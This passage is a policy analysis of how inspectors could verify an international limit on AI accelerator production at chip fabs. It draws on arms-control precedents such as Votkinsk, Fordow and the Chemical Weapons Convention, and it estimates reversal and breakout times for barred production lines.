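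Precise wafer counts would be of limited use, however, because many existing chips cannot be traced. *How to Catch a GPU* cites public data in which 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million chips have no known owner. According to the paper, further work could trace most of these but would probably leave about a million unaccounted for. A fab diverting 1,000 wafers a month would take four years to divert that many chips. It would therefore make little sense to delay an agreement until inspectors could account for every wafer.

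### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

Arms inspectors have already dealt with a factory that could make both a permitted product and a banned one. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The Votkinsk plant had assembled SS-20s and continued to assemble the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside, and an SS-25's canister was large enough to hide an SS-20.

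From 1988 to 2001, up to 30 American inspectors lived near the missile plant at Votkinsk and watched its gates day and night. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. The Americans could not enter the Votkinsk factory, but they measured the vehicles coming out and examined any big enough to hold an SS-20 missile. They could X-ray the missile canisters and have eight a year opened to look at the missile inside.

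A barred line is in much the same position as the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and the inspections there are an attractive model. Inspectors did not have to see how the plant made its missiles, which kept most of its secrets safe. They could also choose which canisters to open, so the Soviet side could never be sure that a hidden missile would get through.

The two governments found it harder to agree on the equipment than on the principle. In March 1990 the Soviets moved several missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two sides were still arguing over how to operate the X-ray machine. An agreement on chips should settle such details before the site rule takes effect, by testing the actual instruments on both sides' products.

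Gate monitoring would also be much less reliable at a fab, because chips are so small. An SS-20 missile was more than 16 metres long, whereas a month's diversion of 1,000 wafers fills 40 boxes, which fit in a van. Cut dies would be even easier to carry out. A die of 814 square millimetres weighs about 1.5 grams, so the roughly 490,000 good dies needed for 250,000 accelerators over a year come to about two kilograms of silicon a day, which fits in a lunch box. Thousands of employees go in and out of a large fab, and inspectors could not search them all for something that small.

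Checks at the gates are more useful for larger objects, such as lithography machines entering the fab. Baker's scheme would include monitoring for machines, parts and building materials as well as chips. For the chips themselves, inspectors would have to rely mostly on the records inside the fab.

The INF Treaty also shows how little inspectors at one known plant can learn about activity elsewhere. According to Baker, the United States took about five years to accuse Russia of violating the treaty after Russia began developing a banned missile, though Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, but even if they had continued, inspectors at the gates of Votkinsk could not have ruled out such a programme at other factories.

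### Proving that a barred line makes no accelerators

At a barred line, where a single accelerator wafer would be a violation, inspectors could start with the masks. A fab cannot print a leading-edge chip without a set of several dozen masks. If the rules allowed only approved designs, the mask maker would give each mask a registered number, and reviewers would compare its pattern with the approved file. The lithography machines would log which mask they used for each wafer. Registering masks is less work than inspecting wafers, since one set can print many thousands of wafers.

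Checking masks is a poor safeguard on its own. A mask is a plate about 15 centimetres square, and an operator who smuggled in one unregistered set could use it for months. The operator could also falsify the machine logs, so inspectors need to check wafers as well.

They would not need to look at very many. Baker uses a formula for the number of items, n, to examine for a probability p of finding at least one violation, when M of the N items are illegal. For a single round of inspection it is

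n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N).

For a barred line that processes 40,000 wafers a month, a 90% chance of detection within the month requires the following samples.

| Accelerator wafers made each month | Accelerators a year | Wafers to examine each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 250,000 | 91 |
| 400 | About 100,000 | 229 |
| 50 | About 12,000 | 1,841 |

A sample of 91 wafers a month, or three a day, would probably expose a large violation at once. Over a year, it would have about a 75% chance of catching a line that made only 50 accelerator wafers a month. Eight lines of this size would need about 8,700 examinations a year in total. Baker reports that the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals and carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, so this workload is not unreasonable, though examining a wafer takes more skill than checking a seal.

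The formula works only if the sample is random and every wafer could be in it. An operator would try to hide boxes of illegal wafers or swap them for legal ones. To prevent this, the operator could be required to enter the contents of each box in a locked record before knowing which boxes inspectors would choose, as nuclear plants do for some IAEA checks. Inspectors would then pick boxes and have perhaps an hour to see them. A leading-edge wafer spends about three months on the line, so an illegal batch started the day after a monthly visit would still be there at the next one.

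Inspectors could easily recognise some accelerators with the naked eye. A wafer of H100-sized dies has 63 large rectangles on it, whereas a wafer of 100-square-millimetre phone processors has about 640 small ones. But the compute dies of AMD's MI300X are hardly bigger than a phone processor, so the wafers look much alike. For these, inspectors would have to use a microscope to compare parts of the circuit with the approved design. Wafers early in production have too little of the circuit on them for a full comparison, so the sample should include some that are nearly finished.

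An operator might also put a few accelerator dies on the same masks as a permitted chip. This would be a poor way to cheat, because every wafer made with those masks would contain the evidence.

Secretly making accelerators on a barred line would involve process engineers, mask handlers and packaging staff, any of whom could tell inspectors. Wasil and colleagues point to the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people who reported misconduct at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Such rewards might work well against a company cheating on its own account. But if a government ordered the cheating, an engineer who spoke up could face prison, and Wasil and colleagues accept that a determined state might cut employees off from inspectors altogether. They suggest regular private interviews, which would at least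 give employees a routine reason to meet inspectors.

### Could a fab keep its trade secrets?

Trade secrets would probably be the main objection to these inspections. A leading-edge process consists of thousands of machine settings that took years and billions of dollars to find. Firms also conceal their yields, since a customer who knows the yield can work out the cost of a chip and demand a lower price. The fab also holds its customers' designs, and a rival of Nvidia or Apple would learn a great deal from them.

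Governments would have their own reasons to object. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, even basic information such as computing capacity could inadvertently reveal other strategic secrets. Taiwan would worry about Chinese inspectors taking TSMC's methods home. China would worry about American inspectors listing the tools at SMIC and their serial numbers, because the list could show US officials how SMIC had obtained the tools and which suppliers to sanction next. An agreement would need a rule, credible to China, that nobody may use inspection data to enforce export controls.

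The usual reply to such objections is managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's broader inspection agreements allow. The host may cover equipment, switch off screens and keep inspectors away from particular documents, but must still give them some way to answer the question they came to investigate. Wasil and colleagues suggest similarly limited access for AI inspections.

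This would work well at barred lines, because an inspector can choose boxes of wafers without seeing a machine's settings or knowing the yield. A device could then compare the wafers with the approved design and report only whether they match. Both sides would have to trust the device, so each should be able to take apart randomly chosen copies of it.

Sealed samples would help with disputed cases. An inspector would pick a wafer, and both sides would seal its container, which would stay at the fab. Nobody would open it unless the device reported a mismatch or another party made a formal accusation. Specialists from both sides would then examine the wafer together. After two or three years, when any dispute should be over, the fab could destroy it. If a wafer sells for $20,000 and the fab cannot return inspected wafers to production, sampling 91 a month would cost about $22 million a year,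 or 0.2% of the line's wafer revenue.

Managed access could not hide a designated fab's yield from the inspectors who verify a production cap, because anyone who knows how many dies the fab made and how many accelerators came out of them can calculate it. The agreement could keep the figures within a small accounting team and publish only combined totals for several fabs. TSMC would still have to let inspectors learn its yield to be on the list. It might well accept this, since the list would also protect it from competition.

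States have accepted intrusive checks before. Baker notes that almost all of them have disclosed where their nuclear energy plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based nuclear weapons. But governments owned those weapons and could decide what to disclose. Most leading-edge fabs belong to companies with shareholders and customers to satisfy, and they would probably demand compensation if a secret leaked. Harack and colleagues describe the conflict between openness and security as the central political problem for some AI agreements, and fab inspections seem likely to face it too.

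### How long could a covert fab stay hidden?

The unexplained plant at Isfahan shows how hard it is for inspectors to search a whole country, and they have usually needed help. Baker studied four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear plants. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War. An agency for chips would presumably depend on intelligence agencies just as much.

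Researchers are more optimistic about fabs. *How to Catch a GPU* says covert fabs are infeasible for now, and Scher and Thiergart think tracking critical equipment could probably prevent covert chip production for years. They add that this could change if other ways of making chips became viable, particularly with the help of highly capable AI.

A fab's size is a weaker reason for this optimism than it appears. Commercial fabs are enormous because large ones make cheaper wafers, but a government that cared less about cost could build a small one for 1,000 wafers a month. If each wafer took 5,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity in total, the fab would draw about 7 megawatts on average. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection for data centers at around 10 megawatts, assuming nobody tries to hide them. A small fab's ducts, tanks and cooling equipment would differ from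 a data center's, but so would those of many ordinary factories.

The machines are much harder to obtain unnoticed. Even a small fab needs hundreds, including at least one EUV machine to make 3 nm chips efficiently. ASML delivers only a few dozen EUV machines a year. Each one fills many trucks and needs ASML's engineers and spare parts to keep running. If ASML opened its records to inspectors, they could visit every EUV machine in the world, check its serial number, and notice if one were missing.

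The time needed to build a new covert fab would also make it easier to detect. Constructing the building, installing the machines and reaching a tolerable yield would probably take three or four years, even with a process that engineers already knew. If intelligence agencies had a 30% chance of discovering the project in any one year, they would have a 76% chance of finding it within four years. With a 15% chance each year, their odds would be about even. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a long construction period gives agencies more chances to discover the fab before its first wafer, which would be early enough to matter.

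A hidden line inside an existing fab that makes older chips is more worrying. The building would already have clean rooms, chemicals, a large power supply and engineers, so satellite images and electricity data would show nothing unusual. SMIC manages without EUV by using older deep-ultraviolet machines several times for each fine layer, and these machines are common in fabs that the agreement would otherwise not cover. A government could reassign some of them and produce accelerators within perhaps two years, although the accelerators would be slower than the newest ones and more of the dies would be faulty.

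Inspectors would need occasional access to older fabs that have the more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, even though these fabs aren't supposed to make accelerators. This would add considerably to the dozen or so leading-edge sites they would already inspect. Without such visits, a barred line in an older fab could plausibly run undetected for years. A new fab with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines seems unlikely to reach large-scale production unnoticed while ASML is the only supplier of those machines.

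Chinese toolmaking could remove that last condition. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The official target for doing so was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Chinese firms have also been developing deep-ultraviolet machines to replace those from ASML and Nikon. Turning a prototype into a machine that runs reliably in a factory takes a long time, but a 15-year agreement signed now would last until the early 2040s.

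If China could make its own lithography machines, foreign sales records and customs data would no longer show how many it had. Inspectors would need to be at the Chinese plants that make the machines, or at least at those that make the mirrors, lenses and light sources. The IAEA monitored Iran's centrifuge parts for the same reason, but it lost count of the centrifuges once Iran ended the monitoring. Inspectors would likewise have to count Chinese lithography machines continuously, starting before the plants made them in quantity.

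## What would converting a leading-edge line mean, and how fast could it be undone?

Inspectors can confirm that a barred line makes no accelerators this month, but its government could decide to start making them next month. How long that would take depends on what the agreement had removed. Iran gave up the uranium at Fordow and most of the centrifuges, yet it resumed enrichment there four days after announcing that it would. An agreement could withdraw only a fab's permission to make accelerators, or it could go as far as removing the fab's lithography machines.

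### Five degrees of conversion

| Conversion | What the line gives up | Nearest measure at Fordow | Effect on its phone chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product ban | Permission only | Idle cascades left in place | None |
| Mask removal | Accelerator masks and design files | Uranium pipework taken off the isotope cascades | None |
| Packaging cut-off | HBM and advanced packaging | Removal of the pipes between cascades | Small |
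| Tool removal | EUV machines or other key tools | The stripped wing | Most production stops |
| Rebuilding | The leading-edge process itself | Cascades rearranged to make isotopes | All leading-edge production stops |

A line barred only from making AI chips would still run every day, so it would be readier to resume making them than Fordow's idle cascades were to resume enrichment. The two cascades that Iran kept spinning without uranium are a closer comparison.

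Removing masks is a weaker restriction than it sounds. A 5 nm design needs about 70 to 75 masks, according to outside estimates reported by Cadence, a chip-design software company. Inspectors could watch a fab destroy them but could not confirm that every copy of the design file was gone, since the designer, the foundry and the mask maker may all have one. There may also be few process files to remove, because accelerators and phone chips use largely the same recipes. If the company running the fab also ran a designated one with the same process, it could fly in a duplicate set of masks within a day.

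A packaging cut-off would leave the line able to make dies but not finished accelerators. The equivalent at Fordow was removing the pipes that linked cascades, which didn't last once Iran stopped complying. By January 2021 Iran was running cascades there in linked pairs. A packaging plant is much harder to replace than pipes, especially while packaging is in short supply. But the cut-off would achieve little in a country with designated packaging plants, because the government could send them the barred line's wafers.

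Removing tools from a fab would damage lawful production more than it did at Fordow. When Iran stripped the first wing, it gave up no production that was still permitted, but a fab without its EUV machines could no longer make 3 nm phone chips efficiently. It might still make 7 nm-class chips with its older machines, though few owners would consider that a conversion.

### Adding up the months

Any kind of reversal takes at least as long as processing a wafer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, so a wafer with 70 to 75 layers takes 70 to 113 days. That rule of thumb predates the wide use of EUV machines, but it fits a more recent figure from van Gerven (2025), whose *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* puts the typical time for a 2 nm wafer at 120 days.

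Some wafers could come out much sooner. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, claims it will need only 50 days, and 15 for urgent orders, though it does not plan mass production until 2027. Established fabs can also rush a few boxes of wafers by moving them to the front of the queue at each machine. A fab could produce some accelerators early this way, but it cannot rush every wafer at once.

If the line had lost its tools, engineers would also have to requalify it by running trial wafers until the results were good enough for customers. TSMC's first fab in Arizona gives some idea of how long this takes. It was making engineering wafers in April 2024 and was due to start volume production in the first half of 2025, according to the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). It actually started in late 2024, so the range is roughly 6 to 14 months. A line that had kept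 most of its tools and staff should be towards the lower end.

The table adds up the steps for three degrees of conversion. The figures for making masks, packaging and reinstalling machines are assumptions.

| Step | Product ban | Mask removal | Tool removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstall EUV machines | – | – | 3–6 months |
| Requalify the line | – | – | 6–14 months |
| Make a set of masks | – | 1–2 months | Done meanwhile |
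| Process the wafers | 2.5–4 months | 2.5–4 months | 2.5–4 months |
| Package and test | 1–1.5 months | 1–1.5 months | 1–1.5 months |
| **Total** | **3.5–5.5 months** | **4.5–7.5 months** | **12.5–25.5 months** |

The estimate for mask removal is probably somewhat too long, because a mask maker can deliver the plates in the order the fab needs them and the first wafers can start before the set is complete. The estimate for tool removal assumes the government can get its machines back. If they were in another country, or if ASML refused to send engineers to install them, the delay could be much longer.

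A second Arizona fab supports the long estimate for tools. TSMC said in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the building was already complete and that volume production would begin in the second half of 2027. Equipping and qualifying a whole fab therefore takes at least 15 months, even for the most experienced company in the industry.

A packaging cut-off would last about as long as a product ban if the government could take over an existing packaging plant and a supply of HBM in the country. A government that had to build its own packaging plant would probably need about two years, and HBM might take longer still.

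The weakest of these measures could be undone faster than the conversion of Fordow. Iran needed four days to start enriching there, while a barred line could start its first accelerator wafer within hours by loading different masks. The time to a useful quantity is a better comparison. The 696 centrifuges that Iran restarted at Fordow would have needed about eight years to produce enough material for one bomb from natural uranium, whereas a barred line could turn out accelerators in large numbers within half a year.

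Neither a product ban nor mask removal would therefore match the JCPOA's one-year breakout time. Either measure would still give other governments several months in which the forbidden wafers were in a building that inspectors knew about. That is longer than the 65 days the JCPOA allowed for restoring UN sanctions, but much shorter than the almost six years the parties took to restore them.

The one-year target also covered everything Iran had, including Natanz. Such a target makes no sense for a country with a designated fab, because it already makes accelerators and would only have to keep them. The speed of reversal matters most in countries that have barred lines and no designated fab. In countries with one, it determines how much production the government could add.

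### The first chip and the first 100,000

Since a few accelerators are of little use for training a leading AI model, the time to a large number matters more than the time to the first. If L is the time to the first regular output and r is the number of accelerators a month after that, the time to N accelerators is

T = L + N / r.

The rate r depends on whichever of wafers, HBM and packaging is scarcest. At about 20 accelerators per wafer, the figure used in the earlier calculation of missing wafers, a line that processes 40,000 wafers a month could supply dies for 800,000 accelerators a month. The world now makes roughly 750,000 a month, so packaging or HBM would almost certainly run out before wafers did.

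The next table applies the formula to a line under a product ban, for which L is 3.5 to 5.5 months.

| What limits production | Accelerators a month | Time to 100,000 | Time to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, if the whole line switches and packaging is unlimited | 800,000 | 3.5–5.5 months | 5–7 months |
| Packaging | 50,000 | 5.5–7.5 months | About 2 years |
| Secrecy, if only 1,000 wafers a month are accelerators | 20,000 | 8.5–10.5 months | About 4.5 years |

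Packaging matters little for the first 100,000 accelerators but a great deal for the first million. The importance of each number depends on how many chips the country already has. Another 100,000 would add only 0.5% to the world's frontier chips, if the public estimate of 20.2 million is right. For a country with hardly any, 100,000 could be enough for a serious training project.

The chips would also need data center space. At around 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, 100,000 accelerators would draw 150 megawatts. TSMC checks that its customers' data centers are progressing, down to the buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. A government planning a breach could prepare the buildings in advance or replace older accelerators in an existing data center. Preparing a new site this large would be hard to hide, which might give other governments some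 warning before the fab had changed anything.

### Fabs that have changed their work

TSMC's conversion of 5 nm tools to 3 nm is the best-documented recent case. In Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, said the conversion would take place mostly in the second half of 2024. He described a one-time cost that would be smaller than the later savings on equipment. TSMC expected it to reduce gross margin by one to two percentage points in that half-year. Its revenue for the period was about $50 billion, so the cost was roughly $500 million to $1 billion.

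This is hard to turn into a cost per wafer because TSMC did not say how many tools it converted. TSMC was still converting tools in July 2026, about two years after it began, although any one group of tools presumably takes much less time.

The conversion suggests that a site rule might achieve little by requiring a line to be rebuilt for an older process. A company could turn a 3 nm line back into a 5 nm line, reusing most of the tools, and later reverse the change in the same way. Many current accelerators are made on 5 nm processes. To have much effect, the rule would have to require a much older process, such as 28 nm, and the removal of the EUV machines.

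Companies have also made larger changes. In August 2012 Samsung announced that it would spend about $4 billion to convert a flash-memory line in Austin, Texas, to make processors for phones and tablets, with full production expected in the second half of 2013. Texas Instruments bought a memory fab in Lehi, Utah, from Micron for $900 million in October 2021 and began making analog chips there in late 2022. Both conversions took roughly a year and started with a working building and clean room.

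Samsung's case is more worrying for a site rule because the company switched from memory to advanced processors. If a barred line had been converted to memory, a determined company with access to tools might switch it back about as quickly. A new fab would take longer. TSMC estimates two to three years for construction and another one to two years to reach full production.

Even very old fabs have some value for this purpose. TSMC is winding down two of its oldest, Fab 2 and Fab 5, and plans to use the space to support leading-edge products. Their present tools handle 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, whereas modern fabs use 12-inch wafers. TSMC's plans show that an agreement should keep track of clean rooms after the tools have gone. They are not evidence that a fab can be converted quickly, because the company has not said what it will put in the space.

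A design cannot always move as easily as the tools. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, said in July 2026 that moving to a new manufacturing process takes about five years. He has an interest in customers believing this, and the figure includes preparing new capacity. But a barred Samsung or Intel line could not use Nvidia's masks from TSMC. Engineers would first have to redo the layout for the new process, which could easily take a year. The 3.5 to 5.5 months estimated above apply only where a suitable design already exists.

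### Keeping a barred line busy

Fordow had little permitted work because the isotope project never got beyond experiments. A line barred from making AI chips would have many possible customers, since phones, cars and small connected devices also use 3 nm chips, and TSMC expects AI agents to increase demand for ordinary server processors (CPUs).

The simplest arrangement would be for TSMC to move accelerators into the designated fab and move phone chips and CPUs out to lines barred from making accelerators. TSMC would then lose little revenue, but it could still make as many accelerators as before unless production were capped.

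One permitted product, the HBM base die, would need special treatment. TSMC's 3 nm lines also make these dies, which sit at the bottom of each stack of memory. A base die is not an accelerator and does little AI arithmetic, but nearly all HBM goes into accelerators, so letting a barred line make base dies would give its government a supply of one of the parts it would need for a breach. It would make more sense to move their production to the designated fabs, where inspectors would already be counting parts.

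Phone chips alone might not use all the freed capacity if the agreement barred a lot of it from making AI chips. Phones brought in 22% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 66% for high-performance computing, and the company said that rising component prices were hurting the consumer market. A line that processed 40,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each would bring in $9.6 billion a year. If 60% of that came from AI chips that the line could no longer make, and other customers took up half of the freed capacity, the owner would lose about $2.9 billion a year in revenue. Most of a fab's costs are fixed, so most of that would be lost profit.

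Someone would have to compensate the owner of a converted line, or the owner's government would probably refuse to sign. The fairest source of the money is the accelerator business, since the designated fabs would gain the orders that others lost. A $500 levy on each of 9 million accelerators a year would raise $4.5 billion, enough to compensate about one and a half such lines. Samsung and Intel would be harder to compensate because they have few accelerator orders now. They would mostly be giving up future orders, and would have an incentive to exaggerate how many they expected.

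Staying busy would also keep the line ready for a reversal. Its engineers would stay in practice and its suppliers would keep servicing the machines. According to Semiconductor Engineering, wafers take longer to process when a technology is new, and the time falls as it matures. Years of making phone chips would therefore shorten the time needed to produce a later batch of accelerators.

It would improve yields too. The simple model used earlier predicts that, at 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 74% of phone dies of 100 square millimetres will be perfect, but only about 9% of accelerator dies the size of an H100's. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the figures rise to 90% and 44%. A fab that reduced its defects to sell more phone chips would therefore increase its potential output of accelerators by a much larger percentage than its output of phone chips.

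Shutting the line down would avoid this, at the cost of the entire $9.6 billion. A short shutdown would not achieve much. After the April 2024 earthquake, TSMC had more than 70% of its tools working again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. After several years without maintenance, the tools would be in much worse condition and many engineers would have left. An idle line would also be easier to inspect, since any wafer on it would be suspicious. But it is hard to imagine a company or government keeping a $20 billion fab idle for 15 years, and the world would needlessly lose its phone chips.

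### The chemical weapons standard

The Chemical Weapons Convention normally requires states to destroy plants that made chemical weapons, but allows conversion to peaceful purposes in exceptional cases. Under Article V, a converted plant must be no easier to turn into a weapons plant than any other peaceful plant that does not use Schedule 1 chemicals.

The OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, describes the process in *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. A state that wants to convert a plant has to justify the request, list the equipment and buildings it wants to keep, and explain how it will prevent a "standby" capability to make weapons. Inspectors visit the plant and recommend conditions, and the convention's member states then decide whether to approve the conversion.

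The state must destroy all specialized equipment and remove any special features of the buildings. The converted plant may not make or use Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, and it needs permission to make other highly toxic ones. Conversions had to be complete within six years of the convention taking effect, with a separate timetable for states that joined late.

For ten years after the OPCW certifies the conversion, inspectors can visit at any time, see every area and piece of equipment, and take samples. The state has to report on the plant's activities every year. After that, the OPCW's Executive Council decides what further checks are necessary.

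Fordow would have failed this standard. Iran kept 1,044 centrifuges there, which are specialized equipment by any reasonable definition, and did not have to show that the plant had no standby capability. Negotiators did write a reversibility test for another part of the JCPOA. The annex in the UN Security Council's resolution exempted some Iranian-made reactor fuel from the limit on enriched uranium, provided that Iran could not readily turn it back into gas. A working group had a year to develop objective technical criteria, and the text suggested adding impurities or using a chemical form that would be hard to reverse.

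### Could a fab meet a similar standard?

Copying the chemical rule word for word would achieve very little. The convention's definitions, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, class custom-designed control panels and dedicated spare parts as specialized equipment, and equipment in general use in the chemical industry as "standard". On a barred line, almost every expensive machine would be standard, because making ordinary phone chips requires it too. Only the accelerator masks and some custom testing equipment would be clearly specialized, and a fab could replace those within a few months.

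Comparing the line with other peaceful plants would be just as weak a test. Any leading-edge line that makes phone chips can also make accelerators, so a line barred from making accelerators could keep all its tools and still pass, because it would be no more capable than other leading-edge lines.

The convention's rule on temporary conversion is more useful. Some states temporarily converted weapons plants to destroy chemical weapons, and restarting production at such a plant had to take at least as long as at one that was closed but under maintenance. A chip agreement could similarly set a minimum time for reversal, but it should also specify a quantity of accelerators, since a few early chips would not matter.

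For example, the parties could require that no barred line be able to supply 100,000 accelerators within 12 months of a decision to do so. If regular output could start after 3.5 months, leaving 8.5 months of production, the line's government would be allowed access to packaging for no more than about 12,000 accelerators a month. Inspectors could check this at packaging plants, much as chemical inspectors check the size of a reaction vessel. The line could keep all its tools and continue making phone chips.

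This rule would work for a country with barred lines and little packaging of its own, but not for Taiwan, where the designated packaging plants could handle far more than 12,000 a month, or for chips that need no advanced packaging. For those chips, the parties would have to rely on the ban itself or remove tools. They would also argue about the estimates, as the United States and Iran did about the output of an IR-1 centrifuge, so a standing technical group should recalculate the estimates every year.

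It is less clear whether a fab could have an equivalent of the impurities that make reactor fuel hard to reuse. Lithography machine makers might be able to lock their machines to print only small dies. The fab then couldn't make a die as large as the H100's, but it could still make small dies for an accelerator that combines many of them, such as AMD's MI300X.

Ten years of checks might be about right for a line that never changed, because the leading processes of 2016 are of little use for competitive accelerators today. But fabs do change their lines, as TSMC's conversion of its 5 nm tools shows, and a barred line that moved to a newer process would be a threat for longer. The ten years should therefore restart with each upgrade. If the agreement also slowed progress at the designated fabs, older lines would stay competitive for longer, and the checks would have to last longer too.
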